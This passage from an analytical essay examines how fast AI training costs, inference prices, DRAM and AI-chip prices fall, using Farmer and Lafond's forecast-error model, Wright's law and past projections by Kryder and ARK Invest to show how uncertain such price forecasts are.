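The figures for the larger models are much less certain. Mosaic sold training services, so it had a reason to advertise a low price. Cottier and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4 is $40 million, but the true figure could be anywhere from $12 million to $160 million, which would put the time for a tenfold drop between 1.2 and 5.3 years. DeepSeek's $5.6 million does not include the cost of another of its models, which it used to produce examples for post-training.

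Still, nothing in the GPT-3 and GPT-4 cases suggests that savings are confined to small models. In another comparison, from Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a saving of 2- to 5-fold a year. If hardware prices also fell at the seven-year pace, the cost of training would fall tenfold in 1.2 to 2.3 years.

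Nobody has publicly reproduced a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP. Some Claude models from 2026 are better than Grok 4 and took less than a fifth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for it. But GPT-5, released within a month of Grok 4, was already about that much more efficient, so the gap reflects how xAI trained Grok 4 as much as later progress in training methods.

### The price of using a model

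People sometimes cite the falling price of AI services as evidence that training is getting cheaper. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens, and GPT-4o mini in July 2024 at $0.15. Ho and colleagues give the newer model a slightly higher ability score, 1.66 against 1.60. The price of input at this level of ability therefore fell 200-fold in 16 months, or tenfold every seven months.

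Training costs did not necessarily fall nearly as fast. A customer pays for the computation that handles each request, plus the seller's margin and some of its other costs. The price can fall because the seller accepts a lower margin or serves more customers at once on the same chip. It can also fall because the model is smaller, since handling a token takes about two FLOP per parameter.

A smaller model can even cost more to train. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of text performs as well as one with 50 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion. Training takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the larger model and 1.8 × 10²⁴ for the smaller one. The smaller model costs 50% more to train but half as much to use, and the computation saved in use makes up for the extra training once the model has processed 6 trillion tokens for customers. Patel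 and Han write that leading developers train on up to 100 times the amount of text that would make training cheapest, to make their models cheaper to use.

Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, involve the opposite trade. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to such models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation. But these models generate many more tokens for each answer, so higher costs for every request offset part of what the developer saves on training.

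## How far ahead can a price trend be trusted?

Even if memory prices keep falling at their long-run rate, a seven-year forecast will typically be off by a factor of three or four. Choosing the wrong past rate can cause a larger error. Based on the rate over several decades, DRAM has a 78% chance of becoming ten times cheaper in seven years, but based on the rate since 2010, the chance is 14%.

### A trend with random steps

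Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly the error of a price forecast grows. They use the natural logarithm of the price, because a price that falls by a fixed percentage each year then follows a straight line. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount plus a random one:

log price this year = log price last year + *μ* + *n*

The fixed amount *μ* is the drift, which is negative when prices fall. The random step *n* comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation *K*. If *K* is 0.38, a price typically ends the year between 32% below and 46% above the level the drift alone would give.

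Because these steps add up, if a shortage makes memory 30% more expensive than expected this year, the forecast for next year starts from the higher price and doesn't assume that the price will later return to its old trend. The more common method is to draw a line through all past prices and treat every departure from it as temporary. Farmer and Lafond found that treating price changes as random steps gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

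To make a forecast, they average the most recent yearly changes to estimate the drift, then extend it from the latest price. The expected squared error in the logarithm is:

variance = *K*² (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

Here *t* is the number of years ahead, *m* is the number of past yearly changes averaged to estimate the drift, and *K* is again the typical size of a random step. The first term comes from future random steps, each of which adds *K*². The second comes from the error in the estimated drift. An average of *m* noisy changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and extending it over *t* years multiplies that variance by *t*².

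Future shocks partly cancel out, but an error in the estimated drift pushes the forecast in the same direction every year. The two contribute equally to the expected squared error when the number of years forecast, *t*, equals the number of yearly changes used to fit the trend, *m*. For example, if an analyst fits a trend to seven years of changes and extends it for another seven, half of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the true drift. If the analyst extends the same trend further, that share rises above half.

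### Forecasts from past dates

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at each date. They started with cost or price records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had become significantly cheaper. For each possible starting year, they estimated *μ* and *K* from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated *K* so they could combine errors for volatile products such as DRAM with errors for stable ones such as milk.

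The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The main reason seems to be that the yearly changes are not independent, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond let a share *θ* of each year's shock carry over into the next year, and setting *θ* to 0.63 matched the errors well. Estimates from the individual records averaged only about 0.25, so the value of 0.63 may also compensate for other faults in the model, such as drifts that change over time.

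When Farmer and Lafond raised the number of past price changes used for each forecast from 4 to 16, the errors shrank about as fast as they would if each technology had a constant drift. This is a good reason to prefer long records, at least where nothing suggests that the drift has changed.

The test probably makes price forecasts look more accurate than they would be in practice. Farmer and Lafond used the full records to exclude 13 technologies that had not clearly become cheaper, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones those would be. Even with those excluded, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slower than forecast. In addition, most of the 53 technologies tested are chemicals, and only four are computer or electronic hardware.

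### DRAM over seven years

For DRAM, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.45 and a *K* of 0.38 from 37 years of data (36 yearly changes). That drift is a fall of 36% a year, the same as in the longest record of memory prices. Over seven years it adds up to −3.15, so the median forecast is a 23-fold fall (e^3.15).

The standard deviation of the error is 0.38 × √(7 + 49/36), or 1.10, which is a factor of 3.0 in the price, so there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the fall will be between 8-fold and 70-fold. A tenfold fall is 2.30 on the logarithmic scale, which is 0.77 standard deviations below the median, so the chance of a fall at least that large is about 78%.

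At the rate Bergal found from 2010, the drift is only −0.16. The median outcome after seven years is then a threefold fall in the price of memory, with about a 14% chance of a tenfold fall and a 15% chance that the price will be higher than at the start.

With the old drift, the expected price fall exceeds the standard deviation of the forecast error within nine months, but with the newer drift this takes almost seven years. At this slower rate, random shocks can hide the trend for most of the forecast.

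A forecast made in 2010 using the long-run drift would have put the 2018 price at about a tenth of its actual level. The chance of prices ending up that far above the forecast was about 1 in 40 if successive price changes were independent, and about 1 in 14 if they were correlated. The slowdown could therefore have been bad luck, but the physical difficulty of shrinking memory cells makes a real change in the drift more likely.

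These percentages depend on three simplifications: independent steps, normally distributed errors, and a *K* that stays the same when the drift changes. The table relaxes the first and the last:

| Assumptions | Median fall in seven years | Typical error | Chance of at least tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift −0.45, independent steps | 23-fold | factor of 3.0 | 78% |
| Drift −0.45, correlated steps | 23-fold | factor of 4.3 | 72% |
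| Drift −0.16, independent steps | 3-fold | factor of 3.0 | 14% |
| Drift −0.16, correlated steps | 3-fold | factor of 4.3 | 21% |
| Drift −0.16, estimated from eight changes | 3-fold | factor of 4.0 | 20% |
| Drift −0.16, *K* reduced to 0.14 | 3-fold | factor of 1.5 | under 1% |

The fifth row accounts for the newer drift being estimated from only eight years of price changes, from 2010 to 2018. Correlated steps and short records both widen the range of outcomes, which makes a tenfold fall less certain at the old drift and more likely at the new one.

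The last row uses a pattern that Farmer and Lafond found across the 53 technologies. Products that get cheaper faster also have larger random steps, with *K* roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the size of the drift. This gives 0.36 for DRAM at its old drift, close to the measured 0.38, but only 0.14 at the newer one. Memory prices have not become less volatile as their decline slowed. If their volatility had fallen as far as the formula predicts, a tenfold fall in price in seven years would be almost impossible.

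### Forecasting from a peak

Counterpoint figures for DRAM revenue and shipments in the third quarter of 2026, reported by TechRadar, imply that the average price rose 4.5-fold in a year. On the logarithmic scale, that is a rise of 1.51, whereas the newer drift predicts a fall of 0.16. The difference is 4.4 times *K*, even with *K* at 0.38. Under a normal distribution, a rise that large would be expected in about one year in 170,000.

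Retail prices rose by similar amounts. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) found in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* that the average price of a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit rose 363% in the year to September, and that of a DDR4 kit rose 294%.

Many records in the 53-technology test contain yearly averages, which would spread a rise like this over two or more years and make each step smaller. Even so, the rise is far too large for a model with normal errors and the old *K*. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of extreme steps in their own data. In their simulations, occasional extreme steps mostly increased errors over short periods. The seven-year ranges may therefore be more reliable than the one-year odds, though they are probably still too narrow.

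A single year like this also changes the next forecast. If it came at the end of the 37-year record, the estimated drift would weaken from −0.45 to −0.40, *K* would rise to 0.49, and the chance of a tenfold fall in the following seven years would drop from 78% to 63%. The effect is much larger with a short record. If the same jump followed eight years of falls at the newer rate, the average yearly change would be slightly above zero, and the forecast would be for memory prices to rise. The averaging method is especially sensitive to a jump at the end of the record because an average of yearly changes depends only on the first and last prices.

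The starting price matters as much as the drift. Suppose memory costs $100 in 2025 and $450 in 2026, then later returns to the path it would have followed by falling 15% a year from 2025. It would cost $32 in 2032 and $27 in 2033. Over seven years, the price falls threefold if measured from 2025 and more than 16-fold if measured from 2026, although the technology improves at the same rate in both cases.

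According to Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months*, some memory products in August 2026 cost up to ten times their lowest recorded price. A tenfold fall would only return those products to their earlier low. TechSpot reported that memory was back at its 2007 price that month, so a trend line starting in 2007 would show no decline.

Farmer and Lafond's model treats every shock as permanent, so it takes the 2026 price as the new baseline. A trend line through all past prices implies that the whole increase will disappear. Neither describes a shortage well, because prices usually fall back after a delay that nobody can predict well. It is better to forecast the long-run decline from a price before the shortage and to treat the fall from the peak separately. A yearly average is also a safer starting point than a single month's price, particularly in records such as Stanford's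 that follow only the cheapest listing.

### AI chips have too short a record

Epoch AI's sales-weighted record of chip prices covers only 2023 to 2025, so its three yearly averages give just two yearly changes. In a seven-year forecast, most of the error would come from the estimated drift, which contributes *t*²/*m* = 24.5, compared with 7 from future shocks. Two changes are also too few to measure *K*. When a forecaster has to estimate *K* from the same data, the expected squared error is finite only with at least four changes.

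Quarterly figures still leave a seven-year forecast uncertain. They provide only 11 changes from which to estimate the trend, and the forecast covers 28 quarters, so uncertainty about the trend still accounts for more than 70% of the variance. The quarters are also not independent, because the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips affected most of them from late 2024.

The pattern across the 53 technologies gives a rough estimate of how far off the seven-year rule could be. A tenfold fall every seven years is a drift of −0.33, which corresponds to a *K* of about 0.27. With 18 years of price history, about as long as the record of Nvidia's data-centre chips, the typical error over seven years would be a factor of 2.3. Even if the rule were right on average, computing power could easily become only 4 times cheaper in that time, or as much as 23 times. None of the 53 technologies was an AI chip,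 so the true uncertainty could be larger or smaller.

The choice of method matters for chips too. *To Store or To Regenerate?* projects a 30% yearly decline in the price of AI chip speed to 2045, and concludes that regenerating an image from its prompt will become cheaper than storing it around 2040. It also reports that a trillion operations per second of 16-bit speed cost $92 on Nvidia's 2017 V100 and $16 on its 2024 B200. That is a decline of 22% a year, or tenfold in about nine years. Over two decades, a 30% yearly decline makes chips about 1,250 times cheaper, while a 22% decline makes them about 150 times cheaper. At the slower rate, regeneration would become cheaper than storage much later.

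### Does it help to know future output?

Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative output instead of time, might give better forecasts because it uses more information. Lafond and colleagues tested this by making forecasts from past dates for 51 technologies, nearly all of them from the earlier test. They assumed that the forecaster knew future output exactly, which gave Wright's law an advantage.

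The two methods still usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Wright's law was slightly more accurate over the longest periods, but few records were long enough to test this. Lafond and colleagues note that Alberth found Wright's law far superior in 2008, using a different statistical method and fewer products.

The errors are similar because cumulative output grows so smoothly that it works almost like a calendar. One year's output may be unusually high or low, but it is only a small part of everything that manufacturers have ever made. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximation for how much of the variation remains:

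variation in growth of cumulative output ≈ *σ* × √tanh(*g*/2)

Here *g* is the average yearly growth in output on a logarithmic scale, *σ* is how much that growth varies from year to year, and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that stays between zero and one when *g* is positive. For DRAM, *g* is 0.63 and *σ* is 0.25, so the formula gives a variation of 0.14, close to the measured 0.13. Both are small compared with the average growth of 0.63, so knowing the output adds little to knowing the year.

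For DRAM, the unexplained yearly price changes have a standard deviation of 0.380 under Wright's law and 0.383 under a simple time trend. For hard disks, the time trend does better, with a standard deviation of 0.314 compared with 0.364 under Wright's law.

A real forecaster would also have to predict output, which adds another source of error. Nor could a forecaster have foreseen the latest price rise from output, since DRAM shipments barely grew that year. Wright's law is more useful for estimating what would happen if companies or governments deliberately expanded production, but only if higher output causes lower costs.

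### Projections that have come due

In *After Hard Drives-What Comes Next?* (2009), Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, and his student Chang Soo Kim assumed that the recording density of hard disks would keep growing about 40% a year. They calculated that by 2020 a 2.5-inch drive with two disks would hold about 40 terabytes and cost about $40, or $1 per terabyte.

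A news report on the study, *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), put the price of a typical 500-gigabyte drive at about $100, or $200 per terabyte. The projection implied that prices would fall 200-fold in eleven years, or tenfold every 4.8 years. That was close to the historical rate for storage, but slower than the 44% annual fall in Farmer and Lafond's hard disk data.

The projection was already out of reach by the middle of the period. The Register (2014) reported that most 2.5-inch drives held 500 gigabytes per disk. Density would have had to grow 85% a year to reach the projected 20 terabytes by 2020. In 2024 the largest 2.5-inch drives still held only one terabyte per disk.

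The price forecast was also far too low. Backblaze, which buys larger and generally cheaper drives, paid $33 per terabyte in 2017 and $14.40 in November 2022. If the price fell steadily between those dates, it was about $20 in 2020, or 20 times the projected price. The news report gives the capacity of the 2020 drive as 14 terabytes instead of 40, which would still make the projected price too low by a factor of seven.

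Farmer and Lafond's *K* for hard disks is 0.32, which gives a typical forecast error of a factor of 3.8 over eleven years. The chance that the price ends up at least 20 times higher than forecast is about 1% if yearly price changes are independent and about 5% if they are correlated. The range around the forecast would therefore have been a useful warning, but few readers would have planned for a price so far from the forecast.

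Kryder and Kim's comparison between technologies held up better. They expected hard disks to remain cheaper per terabyte than any solid-state rival in 2020, and disks are still cheaper than flash. The news report, however, said flash would reach technical limits before 2020. Flat flash cells did stop shrinking, but makers kept lowering the price by stacking them, so the study was too pessimistic about flash, as well as too optimistic about disks.

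Backblaze has misjudged disk prices in both directions. In 2017 it said they could not fall much further, but they fell another 56% over the next five years. Its later forecast of one cent per gigabyte by mid-2025 was too optimistic.

Forecasts of training costs have used even shorter records. According to VentureBeat, the investment firm ARK Invest found that training ResNet-50, a program that classifies images, cost about $1,000 on a public cloud in 2017 and about $10 in 2019. ARK described this as a tenfold fall each year and expected the cost to keep falling at that rate to $1.

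Two yearly changes are weak evidence of the long-run trend, and much of this fall came from gains that are hard to repeat. Nvidia's V100 chip was about 19 times as fast as a chip from three years earlier, partly because of its tensor cores. Better software then made training on the same V100 about nine times as fast between 2018 and 2019. Once software uses most of a chip's capacity, little more speed can be gained this way. VentureBeat also cites an OpenAI estimate that the computation needed for a given accuracy on images halved every 16 months. At that rate, a tenfold saving would take 4.4 years.

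ARK's analyst James Wang expected progress to slow eventually, perhaps over decades. But from the start, the cost of training language models fell by much less than tenfold a year. At that rate, the cost of matching GPT-2 would have fallen from $43,000 in 2019 to less than half a cent in 2026, but Karpathy paid $73.
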